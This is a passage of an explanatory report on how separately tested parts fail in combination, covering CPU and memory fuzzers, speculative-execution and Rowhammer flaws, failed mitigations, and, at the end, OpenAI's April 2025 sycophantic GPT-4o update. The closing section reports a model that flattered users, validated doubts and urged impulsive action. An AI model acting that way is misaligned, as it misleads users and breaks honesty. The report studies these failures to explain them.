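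Hardware has no equally general sign of failure. Of the 52 fuzzers in Abarajithan and colleagues' survey, 21 compare the design's behavior with a reference model. This is the most common oracle, but it can miss leaks. Six fuzzers have no pass-or-fail check and only report how much of the design they have exercised.

Researchers who test finished chips often have no reference model of the chip's internal behaviour, so they compare runs that should agree. The flaws they can find depend on what they change between runs.

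### Zenbleed: running a program in two ways

*Zenbleed*, by Google's Tavis Ormandy, describes a fuzzer that ran each random program in two versions. The second version had extra instructions that limited how far the core could run ahead or reorder its work. The two versions might take very different times, but they should finish with the same results, and for one program they didn't.

The cause was a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors. Programs running on one core share a pool of storage for its largest registers. When a program clears part of a register, the core marks that part as zero and releases the storage, which another program can then use. If the core did this because of a wrong prediction, it has to undo the change. Under rare conditions, it removed the mark but didn't restore the original data, so the register showed whatever was in the storage. An ordinary program could use this to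 read about 30 kb of other programs' data per second from each core, even from other virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out.

Zenbleed occurred only when several events happened within a precise window, so tests of each mechanism alone would probably have missed it. Ormandy could find it by comparing final results because it put a wrong value in a register, which violates the architecture's specification. This method would have missed Spectre and Meltdown, which don't change those results.

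Ormandy notes that manufacturers fuzz their own chips extensively, and suggests that two differences, the oracle and guidance from performance counters, helped him find what they had missed. Performance counters are built into processors and count internal events. They guided the fuzzer to an optimisation involved in the flaw without his having to specify it in advance. He reported the flaw to AMD on 15 May 2023, and AMD released an update for the processors' microcode, the internal programs that carry out complex instructions.

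*Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined Ormandy's oracle with more detailed guidance by unlocking an engineering mode on an Intel chip and recording which parts of its microcode each test ran. The fuzzer found two previously unknown speculative-execution flaws and rediscovered a class of flaws that researchers had first found by hand. Its tests reached only 16% of the microcode locations that it could monitor.

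### GhostWrite: running a program on different chips

Another way to test a chip is to compare it with others that share its architecture. This works well for RISC-V, an open architecture that many companies implement. Companies can add their own instructions, and because nobody keeps a central list of these additions, two companies may use the same binary encoding for different instructions.

Fabian Thomas and Michael Schwarz, at the German research centre CISPA, ran the same instructions on all five RISC-V processors then available in consumer products. When one chip responded differently from the rest, they examined it. Michely (2024) reports in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* that the two researchers found three flaws in chips from T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba. The worst, GhostWrite, let any program on the C910 processor read and change physical memory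 directly, bypassing the kernel's protections. Owners could stop it only by turning off a group of instructions that provides some of the chip's core functions. The other two flaws let a program halt the processor.

GhostWrite is a plain defect in which the processor did something its architecture forbids. Comparing chips works well for finding such defects because they are unlikely to appear in every maker's design. It works less well for flaws that come from a shared design idea. If five processors all speculated in the same unsafe way, for example, their results would match. Lenzen and colleagues point out that the method misses flaws that all the chips share and raises false alarms when chips differ for legitimate reasons.

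### Revizor: running a program with different data

Oleksenko and colleagues built Revizor in 2021 to look for leaks in commercial chips, without access to their designs, by changing the data a program works on and comparing the traces. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate a short random program and a set of random inputs for it.
2. Run the program on the chip with each input, and record the traces it leaves in the cache.
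3. Run it with the same inputs on a model, a software emulator that lists everything the testers already expect the chip to reveal.
4. Compare how much information each reveals about the inputs.

The model serves as a leakage contract. It is much simpler than the chip, so its list rarely matches what is in the cache. Revizor therefore never compares the two directly. It looks for a pair of inputs that give identical lists in the model but different traces on the chip. In this invented example, letters stand for cache lines:

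| Input | The model expects | The chip's cache shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and C |
| 2 | A | A and D |
| 3 | B | B and C |

The model's list is incomplete for all three inputs, but only comparing inputs 1 and 2 reveals an unexpected leak. According to the model, an observer can't tell them apart, yet C and D show which one the program used. Inputs 1 and 3 also leave different traces, but the model already predicts this. Input 3 can't reveal an unexpected leak because no other input shares its list. Revizor limits the randomness of its inputs so that more of them share a list.

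Oleksenko and colleagues began with a strict model that allowed no leaks through speculation. On an Intel Skylake processor, Revizor needed about five minutes on average to find a leak of the Spectre bounds-check type. They then added this leak to the model so that Revizor would ignore it and report others. By repeating this, they found other known flaws and two new variants, both of which existing defences stopped. In the variants, how long a division takes affects whether discarded work has time to leave a trace in the cache, so the cache reveals something about the number being divided.

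The same method can test what people believe about a chip. Some proposed defences assumed that a write doesn't affect the cache until the processor makes it final. Revizor found a counterexample on one of two Intel processors, which confirmed a prediction by CheckMate.

Random programs find these flaws quickly because, as Oleksenko and colleagues explain, many different programs can trigger each leak, and a tester needs to find only one. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence than finding one. In one of their set-ups, Revizor found no violation in 24 hours of testing but found one later, during a separate evaluation of the software.

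### Six processors and 88 machine-days

The first version of Revizor ran all its test programs inside the kernel, so it couldn't test whether the kernel's secrets leaked to ordinary programs. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended it to test the boundaries between virtual machines, between programs, and between the kernel or host system and the software it runs. Under their basic model, nothing about the victim's data should cross the boundary.

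They tested three Intel and three AMD processors of the x86 family, which runs most PCs and servers. Some dated from before Meltdown and some from after. They ran 304 campaigns, each with up to 100,000 random programs and 50 inputs per program. In total, they ran almost 30 million programs and took more than 20 billion measurements over 88 machine-days.

Measurements on real processors are noisy, so the same program can leave different traces each time it runs. The tool therefore measured each input 15 times and compared the distributions of the results. If they seemed to differ, it took larger samples, of up to 320 measurements, and reported a leak only if the difference remained. This found known leaks about ten times faster than always using the largest sample, but the first comparison could miss a weak leak. The whole study produced only two false positives, both caused by bursts of noise.

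The tool detected all six known leaks that were possible in the set-up, including Meltdown and Foreshadow. It also found four new ones:

| What leaks | Affected processors in the study | Likely severity, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Data that another virtual machine has recently used | AMD Zen 4 | Potentially high |
| Values that the kernel has recently stored | AMD Zen 4 | Moderate to high |
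| An auxiliary register, usually holding the processor's ID number | AMD Zen 1 and all three Intel processors | Low |
| Some of the processor's configuration settings | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 4 | Low |

Intel had already documented the leak from the auxiliary register. AMD had said its processors were not vulnerable to leaks of this kind, but both low-severity findings contradicted that.

The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers in June 2024. AMD made the results public thirteen months later under the name Transient Scheduler Attacks. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes them as new speculative attacks based on instruction timing. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-7029* lists servers with Zen 3 processors among the affected systems, a generation the researchers had not tested.

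The study also shows that such a tool can help check repairs. Linux developers nearly adopted a patch for a leak from the processor's division unit, and replaced it only after security experts reviewed it. When the researchers tried the rejected patch, their tool detected that it didn't work.

To measure reliability, the researchers repeated the successful experiments ten times with different random programs. The tool found most leaks within an hour, but it missed a known leak in 4% of runs. A few hard-to-trigger leaks probably account for most of the misses, so repeating the test helps less than the 4% rate suggests. If all leaks were equally hard to find, two runs would both miss one only about once in 600 attempts.

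The tests also didn't cover programs that share memory, or attacks in which one program misleads another's branch predictor, as in the second version of Spectre. Oleksenko and colleagues called for a larger study.

### Memory: an easy oracle and a hard search

Failures are easier to recognise when fuzzing memory for Rowhammer than when fuzzing processors, because any bit that changes without a write is a failure. The hard part is finding an order of memory accesses that gets past a defence whose workings the manufacturer keeps secret.

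*TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) reports that many practitioners believed target row refresh had ended the Rowhammer problem in DDR4 memory. The paper's fuzzer, also called TRRespass, flipped bits on 13 of 43 modules, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Demo Blacksmith Rowhammer Slamming Through DDR4 Security Wall, Is DDR5 Safe?* TechRadar's *Your DDR4 memory could be facing serious assaults* gives the share as 31%, which fits 13 of 42 slightly better.

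A module that withstood TRRespass might have had a sound defence, or the fuzzer might have been unable to generate the accesses that would defeat it. In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues found evidence for the second. They noticed that every published attack accessed its chosen rows uniformly, and that the defences exploited this regularity. Their fuzzer, Blacksmith, also tried irregular patterns, which a fuzzer limited to uniform ones could never find, and it flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. Packet Storm's *This new attack bypasses Rowhammer defenses in most DRAM, say researchers* reports that they ran the fuzzer for 12 hours on sampled modules to find effective patterns.

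### DejaVuzz: finding what the formal models left out

If a processor's design is open, researchers can fuzz it in simulation and observe every internal signal. *DejaVuzz* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open designs: BOOM, which was also used in work on UPEC, and XiangShan, which has about 893,000 lines. The fuzzer simulates two copies of the processor with different secrets, somewhat as UPEC does, and tracks which internal parts the secret affects. It favours tests that carry the secret into new parts. Unlike UPEC, it checks only the programs it runs, so it can handle larger designs but can't prove them safe.

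DejaVuzz found five previously unknown leaks. Earlier formal analyses of BOOM had missed three of them, which Xu and colleagues attribute to details that the formal models left out. One of the three involved the list of addresses that BOOM uses to predict where functions will return. Discarded work can change this list. After a wrong prediction, BOOM restored the top entry but not the entries below it, which could still reveal a secret. A formal model that described this step only as "restore the list" would have missed the leak.

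One of the XiangShan leaks came from two connected parts that handled addresses of different lengths. When a program used an illegal address, the receiving part dropped the extra digits, leaving a valid address that could be the location of a secret. XiangShan's developers fixed all the leaks in their processor, while BOOM's maintainers left the leaks in theirs for future research.

Xu and colleagues also examined 75 suspicious tests from an earlier fuzzer, SpecDoctor, and concluded that only 17 were real leaks. In most of the others, the secret was still in the data cache, but the discarded work hadn't turned it into anything an attacker could measure. SpecDoctor had run for nearly a week without confirming any of the suspected leaks. DejaVuzz avoids most such false alarms because its users mark when the contents of each internal buffer are still in use. People who understood the design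 had to write these annotations by hand, 212 lines for BOOM and 592 for XiangShan.

### Knowing what to look for

Most fuzzers for transient execution flaws appeared after researchers had learned from Spectre and Meltdown what to look for, and some started from known attacks. *CPU Fuzzing for Discovering Hardware-caused Information Leakage* (Schwarz, 2022) describes Transynther, which randomly changed the code for Meltdown and several related attacks. In 26 hours it reproduced seven known attacks and found one new vulnerability, Medusa. With a small change, it also revived an old attack on Intel's Ice Lake processors, which reported that they had no such vulnerabilities.

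Osiris, another fuzzer that Schwarz describes, searched for side channels by timing combinations of instructions. In about four days per processor, it rediscovered two known channels and found four new ones. Schwarz compared the processor fuzzers of the time to software fuzzers in 1990, because most had no guidance and each covered a narrow range of flaws. These simple tools still found a lot, which suggests that nobody had searched very hard before.

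Researchers could probably have built a fuzzer that found Spectre ten years before people discovered it. Software fuzzing dates from 1990, and Percival had published cache-timing attacks in 2005. Revizor found Spectre within minutes, even though its strictest model doesn't include branch prediction. But researchers would have needed a reason to check what discarded work leaves in the cache, and few people thought it mattered. Revizor's developers also had known attacks to test their tool on, and they designed it to favour combinations of instructions likely to cause speculation.

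A fuzzer can produce a program that makes a processor leak data, but people still have to work out how the leak happens, how dangerous it is, and which other processors might have it. Oleksenko and colleagues inspected every reported violation by hand, and when they wrote their paper they still didn't know the root cause of the leak between virtual machines. They set aside another suspected leak, on the Zen 1 processor, because AMD couldn't reproduce it.

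### How many factors does a failure need?

Even the largest of these campaigns tried a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Research on software suggests that testers may not need to try every combination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures from 1999 to 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors triggered most of them. A two-factor failure might occur only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, for example. Progressively fewer failures needed three or more factors, and NIST has not seen one that needed more than six.

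If no failure needs more than six factors, testers can find them all by covering every combination of six. Each test covers many combinations at once, so this takes far fewer tests than there are combinations. The earlier example of 30 parts with ten settings each had 43,500 combinations of settings for pairs of parts. A test that gives every part a setting covers 435 of them, so the theoretical minimum is 100 tests, and a few hundred should be enough in practice. For combinations of six parts, the minimum is a million tests, which is still far fewer than the almost 30 million programs that Oleksenko and colleagues ran.

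NIST's evidence comes from software and applies only partly to hardware. Hardware failures also seem to involve few factors. Meltdown, for example, needs a core that executes instructions early, a permission check that takes effect late, a cache that retains traces of the access, and a clock to detect them. But the count depends on how one divides the processor into parts. NIST also counted only failures that somebody had noticed. Failures that need many conditions at once may be undercounted because they are less likely to occur by chance, though an attacker can create those conditions on purpose.

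NIST's method also requires testers to list the relevant factors and their settings in advance. For Rowhammer, the important factor was how often a program opened one row between refreshes, and a list of which parts are on or off doesn't include that. Even a complete list doesn't help if the usual oracle can't detect the failure, as with Spectre and Meltdown.

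## Which method found which flaw, and did repairs last?

Of the 22 flaws in the table below, six were found by human reasoning and reverse engineering, six by fuzzing, three by measurement and one by formal modelling. The other six are not classified. Thirteen of the 22 got past a mitigation that was already in use.

The table lists named flaws that became public between 2014 and 2026 and affected chips that anyone could buy. Each flaw either revealed a new way for data to leak or change, or defeated a mitigation. Attacks that share one idea get one row, so the table leaves out Medusa, a ZombieLoad relative that a fuzzer found, and ZenHammer, which The Hacker News describes as the first Rowhammer variant to work on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 systems.

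"Not classified" means that the table's sources explain how a flaw works but not how anyone found it. The discoverers didn't necessarily keep their method secret.

| Flaw | Year | Parts that interacted | How outsiders first found it | Did it get past an earlier mitigation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | 2014 | Neighbouring rows of memory cells | Measurement (how memory makers first noticed it is unclear) | No |
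| Meltdown | 2018 | Out-of-order execution, late permission check, cache | Human reasoning | No |
| Spectre | 2018 | Branch predictor, cache | Human reasoning | No |
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Out-of-order execution, address translation, cache | Not classified | No; kernel isolation was never meant to protect Intel's enclaves |
| SpectrePrime | 2018 | Speculation, messages between caches | Formal modelling | No; existing software fixes stopped it |
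| RIDL and ZombieLoad | 2019 | Speculation, buffers for data in transit | Not classified | Yes: some chips with hardware fixes for Meltdown |
| TRRespass | 2020 | Memory rows, a defence with few counters | Fuzzing | Yes: target row refresh |
| Blacksmith | 2022 | Memory rows, a defence suited to regular accesses | Fuzzing | Yes: target row refresh |
| Retbleed | 2022 | Function returns, branch predictor | Not classified | Yes: retpoline |
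| Inception | 2023 | Branch predictor, return predictor | Not classified | Yes: AMD's fix for Retbleed |
| Downfall | 2023 | Speculation, shared buffer for large registers | Not classified | Yes: fixes for the 2019 buffer flaws |
| Zenbleed | 2023 | Speculation, shared register storage | Fuzzing | No |
| RowPress | 2023 | Memory rows, long opening times | Measurement | Yes: defences that only count openings |
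| GhostWrite | 2024 | None; a plain defect in one group of instructions | Fuzzing | No |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Late predictor updates, switches into the kernel | Not classified | Yes: Intel's isolation of the predictor |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | 2025 | Instruction scheduling, cache, store queue | Fuzzing | Yes: existing protections against leaks |
| Phoenix | 2025 | Memory rows, refresh schedule | Reverse engineering | Yes: DDR5's built-in defence |
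| ColumnDisturb | 2025 | Memory cells that share a column | Measurement | No |
| Floating Point Divider State Sampling | 2026 | Speculation, leftover data in the division unit | Fuzzing | Unclear |
| TONTOU | 2026 | Interrupts, branch predictor | Human reasoning | Yes: clean-ups of the predictor |
| Branch Target Reuse | 2026 | Just-in-time compilers, branch predictor | Human reasoning | Yes: Linux's Spectre defences |
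| SKYFALL | 2026 | Cache lookup, saved state of virtual machines | Reverse engineering | Yes: fixes for Transient Scheduler Attacks |

RIDL, ZombieLoad and Downfall all leak old data from inside the core. RIDL and ZombieLoad belong to the buffer-sampling flaws of 2019. The security researcher Daniel Moghimi disclosed Downfall in 2023. It involves "gather" instructions, which collect values from scattered places in memory. When an affected Intel processor ran one speculatively, it could pass on leftover data from a buffer that programs share. The fixes for the 2019 flaws didn't stop this. The team that found Fallout, also in 2019, reported that Intel's first hardware fixes for Meltdown left some new processors more exposed to Fallout than older ones.

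### Reading the count

People studying one predictor or buffer in detail probably found most of the six unclassified flaws. If so, human reasoning has uncovered clearly more flaws than fuzzing has. That wouldn't prove it is the better method, because nobody knows how much effort went into each. The 2025 isolation study reported its machine time, but people rarely record the months they spend reading manuals and trying ideas.

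Researchers also seldom publish failed searches. Fogh's post about his unsuccessful attempt at Meltdown is an exception. A team that spent a year on a formal model and found nothing would probably not publish that result.

The discoveries also build on one another. Daniël Trujillo helped discover Inception in 2023 and TONTOU three years later, and TONTOU's main attack revives Inception. SKYFALL builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks, so a fuzzer deserves some of the credit for SKYFALL, which the table assigns to reverse engineering. CISPA reports in *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) that its researcher Ruiyi Zhang found a second flaw in AMD's cloud security features, after an earlier one called CacheWarp. According to OODA Loop's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*, the new flaw lies in how the processor synchronises the unit that tracks a program's stack,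 its working area in memory.

The sample is also tiny. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in a single round of announcements by Intel and AMD in November 2026, though many were in software and graphics products. Chipmakers also influence what counts as a new flaw. When a researcher reported that certain string instructions could leak information through timing, AMD classified the behaviour as a variant of known techniques and did not list it as a separate vulnerability.

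The kinds of flaw each method found are more informative than the totals. Measurement found three physical effects in memory, which no processor design file describes. Four of the six flaws that fuzzing found produced an outright error, such as a flipped bit or a wrong register value, which is easy to detect automatically. The other two leaked data, so finding them required a check designed to recognise leaks. Xen's advisory *x86: Floating Point Divider State Sampling* (2026) credits the discovery of one of these leaks to CISPA researchers and their automated detection tool, TREVEX.

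For three of the human finds, all from 2026, researchers started by examining a defence, identifying the assumptions behind it, and testing whether they were true. Existing fuzzers weren't built to do this, although a fuzzer with the right oracle might still have found the same leaks by chance.

### Repairing the branch predictor

The longest series of failed repairs was for the version of Spectre in which an attacker misleads the predictor about where a branch leads. Processor makers could have prevented it by giving up this kind of prediction, but that would have made processors much slower. Instead, they kept the predictor and tried to stop one program's history from affecting predictions for another.

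*TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, describes how Retbleed exposed a flaw in retpoline, the early software fix. Retpoline relied on processors predicting function returns separately from other branches, but this separation was incomplete. On Intel processors the return predictor could run out of entries, and on AMD processors an attacker's branches could collide with the record for a return.

AMD responded by routing every return in the kernel through one place and clearing the predictor's record of that place whenever a program called the kernel. But AMD's predictors sometimes predicted a branch at an instruction that wasn't one. Inception used these errors to corrupt the return predictor after the clean-up. AMD then moved the clean-up to just before each return, where the kernel inserts a safe prediction.

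Intel's newer processors isolate the kernel's predictions in hardware, and attackers found ways around that too:

| Mitigation | What it relied on | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Returns don't use predictions that an attacker can influence | Retbleed (2022) |
| AMD's clean-up on entry to the kernel | Nothing corrupts the return predictor afterwards | Inception (2023) |
| Intel's isolation of predictor entries | A program can't influence the kernel's predictions | Branch History Injection (2022), through the record of recent branches; Branch Privilege Injection (2025), through updates that arrive late |
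| Intel's clearing or isolation of the branch history | The kernel's own code won't mislead its predictor | Training Solo (2025) |
| AMD's clean-up before each return | Nothing else runs between the clean-up and the return | TONTOU (2026) |

Some of these repairs held for a while because an attack seemed impractical. Experts first thought Branch History Injection required eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, so system makers stopped ordinary users from loading such programs. In 2024 researchers carried out the attack without it. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) describes another attack on the branch history record, Chimera, which crosses privilege boundaries with all Spectre mitigations turned on.

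*SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence, attributes such failures to implementation mistakes, bad trade-offs between security and speed, unclear ideas of what an attacker can do, and optimistic assumptions. Most of the failures in the table involve the last of these.

### TONTOU: the gap after a clean-up

A processor can't clean its predictor and use it at the same instant. According to MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, there is always a gap between the two, sometimes only a few instructions wide. The name TONTOU, short for "time of neutralization to time of use", adapts that of an old software flaw in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

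Trujillo and Yan used interrupts to get into the gap. An interrupt makes the core pause its work and run other kernel code. Running that code changes the predictor, and the researchers found ways to exploit the change. Ordinary programs can cause interrupts by setting timers, which trigger one when they expire. Kernel developers had assumed that interrupts were harmless here because an attacker doesn't write the code that handles them.

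The researchers caused wrong predictions in the kernel on recent Intel and AMD processors. On an AMD Zen 2 machine with the latest mitigations, their full attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it located the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password in 18 minutes. Reading a gigabyte at that speed would take nearly six years, so the attack is only useful against small, valuable secrets. Some other attacks on repaired processors have been much faster.

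The researchers reported the behaviour to AMD and Intel in February 2026, and both confirmed it. AMD planned a kernel patch. Intel paid a discretionary bonus but considered a fix unnecessary because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". It also said that its existing guidance covered this category of attack. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings don't stop the attack. Arm, which uses similar defences, classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it doesn't actively protect against.

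In August, *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) described AMD as fixing the problem and Intel as preferring to pay a bounty. Intel's response has some justification, since the researchers completed the full attack only on an AMD processor. But they also showed that Intel's defence relied on the same false assumption.

### Branch Target Reuse: old predictions for new code

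A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Web browsers use one for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel has one for small filter programs. When the compiler no longer needs a piece of code, it frees the memory and may later put different code there.

Processors never officially run old code after new code has replaced it, so their results are correct. However, they may keep the old predictions. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), from the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, shows that an old prediction can send the core speculatively into the middle of the new code. The core can then skip a safety step at the start, or misread harmless data as instructions. The compiler and the predictor both still meet their guarantees, so this failure is as purely emergent as Spectre.

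The group's attack read 8 bytes per second from the Linux kernel on modern Intel processors with all enabled mitigations in place. That was fast enough to obtain the administrator's scrambled password, because the attack used the kernel's own records to locate it and didn't need to read much else. In Firefox, the group confirmed that old predictions survive and estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but a complete browser attack would take more work. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, the compiler's other activity wiped the predictions before anyone could use them. The researchers don't think this accidental protection is fundamental.

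Hardware makers replied that processors already have a way to clear the predictor and that software should use it. Linux and Oracle have released fixes. The Linux fix for Intel and AMD processors clears the predictor on every core when a filter program reuses memory that held an earlier filter program. It also discourages such reuse.

This clearing operation has itself needed repair. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* describes an attack by one program on another that worked even if the victim used the operation, until Intel fixed the operation in a 2024 microcode update. Few victims would have used it anyway, since the only program the discoverer had seen doing so was Google Chrome.

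### Zen 5 and the Transient Scheduler Attacks

*x86: Transitive Scheduler Attacks*, an advisory from the project that maintains the Xen virtual machine software, describes two of the Transient Scheduler Attacks found in the 2025 isolation study. One leaks data through the store queue, which holds data on its way to memory, and the other through the data cache nearest the processor core. AMD announced both in July 2025 and at first said that its newest processors, Zen 5, were not vulnerable to either.

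The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that by November 2026 AMD had changed its position and said that Zen 5 processors were "impacted differently" from earlier ones. AMD also added a third flaw, which Xen calls TSA-Fill and which may reveal data in the nearest cache. The original study had not tested a Zen 5 processor, so customers had to rely on AMD's assessment for that generation.

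The fix depends on several parties. AMD supplies firmware, the operating system's makers supply a patch, and a cloud company has to tell each virtual machine what kind of processor it is on so that the patch turns on. Google warned customers that they had to stop a virtual machine completely and start it again, because restarting the operating system inside it wasn't enough. When Google published this advice, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the third flaw only in its unstable edition.

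### SKYFALL: a gap in the fix

SKYFALL, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published the same week, attacks a stronger protection, AMD's SEV-SNP. An ordinary virtual machine has to trust the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server. SEV-SNP encrypts and guards a virtual machine's memory so that even a malicious hypervisor can't read it.

The flaw involves a shortcut that AMD's processors use to find data in the cache. A piece of data can be in any of several slots, and checking them all takes time, so the processor guesses the slot from a short code calculated from the data's address. Different addresses can have the same code, so the guess can be wrong. The core later checks the full address, but by then it may have speculatively used data from the wrong slot.

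The Transient Scheduler Attacks exploited codes calculated from virtual addresses, the private numbering each program uses. *SKYFALL* reports that the processor also calculates codes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore pick an ordinary address whose code matches that of protected data. This works only if the protected data is still in the cache, and AMD's mitigations should have removed it.

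The researchers found cases that the clean-up missed. One occurs when the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). By the time the start fails, the processor has already loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it leaves that data there. The mitigation evidently covered successful starts but not failed ones.

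In one test the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. They had modified the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, though they say a real attacker could use a known technique to reach the same moment. They also read protected system memory and decrypted microcode updates. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send the accompanying firmware to server makers in November.

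The other attack in that report, Mior, defeats SEV-SNP without speculation. As a server starts, a security processor on the chip fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. Another ETH Zurich team diverted these entries to a graphics card it controlled. The team believes the security processor reads the entries back to check them, and if so, the card returned the expected values. Start-up finished without an error, although part of the real table was empty. Two earlier attacks had also corrupted this table during start-up, and the fix for one of them doesn't prevent Mior.

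### How severe do the makers think these flaws are?

Makers generally rate the flaws lower than their discoverers do. TechSpot reports that AMD rated the isolation study's two main flaws medium, below the researchers' estimates, and the two lesser ones low. AMD stressed that the flaws were very complex to exploit and required access to the machine. Google also rates the three flaws on Zen 5 as medium, and in November 2026 neither company reported any real attacks using them. AMD scored Floating Point Divider State Sampling 2.0 out of 10 because the leak reveals limited data and privileged code seldom uses the affected operations.

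People who find flaws benefit from high severity ratings and manufacturers benefit from low ones, so some disagreement is inevitable. AMD's reasons are sensible for each flaw alone, but attackers can combine flaws. SKYFALL later used the medium-rated scheduler flaws to read confidential virtual machines, once someone had found data that the clean-up missed. Rating flaws one at a time can miss such combinations for much the same reason that testing parts one at a time can miss Spectre.

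### Repairs that have held

The table exaggerates how often repairs fail, because its rule for including flaws favours those that defeat repairs. A repair that nobody has beaten, such as kernel page-table isolation, doesn't get a row. That repair closed the direct route to kernel memory that Meltdown used. None of the later flaws in the table reopens it, and makers have since built processors without it. Existing software fixes also stopped SpectrePrime and the two new variants that Revizor found.

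Isolation keeps the secret where the core can't access it. The predictor repairs leave the predictors shared, so they depend on the predictors being cleared whenever necessary, including after interrupts and while a compiler reuses memory. Trujillo and Yan note that most deployed defences of this kind rely on the same assumption, so a single attack might break several at once. Separating the predictors completely would probably last longer, but it would require more circuitry or slow the processor.

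### Chips without the repairs

Even a good repair protects only the systems that receive it. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) tested every out-of-order RISC-V processor on the market, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920, and found them all vulnerable to Spectre. Many people had thought commercial RISC-V chips were too simple for Spectre, and most earlier research had used open academic designs. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) lists the four main variants, which exploit predictions about whether to take a branch, where a branch leads, where a function returns, and whether a read depends on an earlier write. On the C910, the researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second, the first such attack on real RISC-V hardware.

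This was more than eight years after Spectre became public, yet compilers, operating systems and applications for these chips had almost none of the defences that were routine elsewhere. Programmers couldn't copy those defences directly, because RISC-V has no instruction dedicated to stopping speculation. As a stopgap, the researchers found by experiment which existing instructions stop it on current chips. Linux has accepted several of their patches, and SiFive and T-Head are working on the problem.

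The C910 and C920 also have the GhostWrite defect. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* estimates that the fix disables about half of the processor's functionality.

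## What has failed when tested AI parts were combined?

AI products have failed when their parts were combined, even after those parts passed tests. But passing tests establishes less about a language model than about a cache. In a product such as ChatGPT, programmers write and specify the engineered parts around the model: the serving code that runs it on many chips, the retrieval system that looks up documents, the tools it can use, and the permissions that limit what it can access. The model itself is learned. It is a network of billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted until it produces useful text. Nobody chose these numbers one by one or documented what each of them does.

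Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that, surprisingly, nobody really knows how such models work internally. Its interpretability team long aimed to explain them fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has focused more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why models have misbehaved. Another is concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as it does more of its thinking without writing it down. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

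Engineers can check a router against its specification, but they can only sample a model's behavior by giving it many inputs and judging the outputs. Some companies publish documents that say how a model should behave, but nobody can check the model's weights against them.

This section covers published cases in which a combination failed even though its parts had passed tests or were thought safe alone. Several cases only partly meet the condition about the parts.

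### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's engineers often test many small adjustments to a model's training separately and then combine them. The update it discusses combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

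One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. At this stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The new signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

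An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance 2 points towards flattery. The frank answer still wins by 1 point with either change alone, but loses by 1 point with both. Each change would pass a test that only checks which answer wins, but measuring the lead would show it falling from 3 points to 1.

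OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. But none of the launch tests measured it, so OpenAI had no oracle for that requirement.

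Testing the model by hand worked better, because some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off even though they were not looking for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this failure because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had probably helped to cause it.

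The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### Three faults at once

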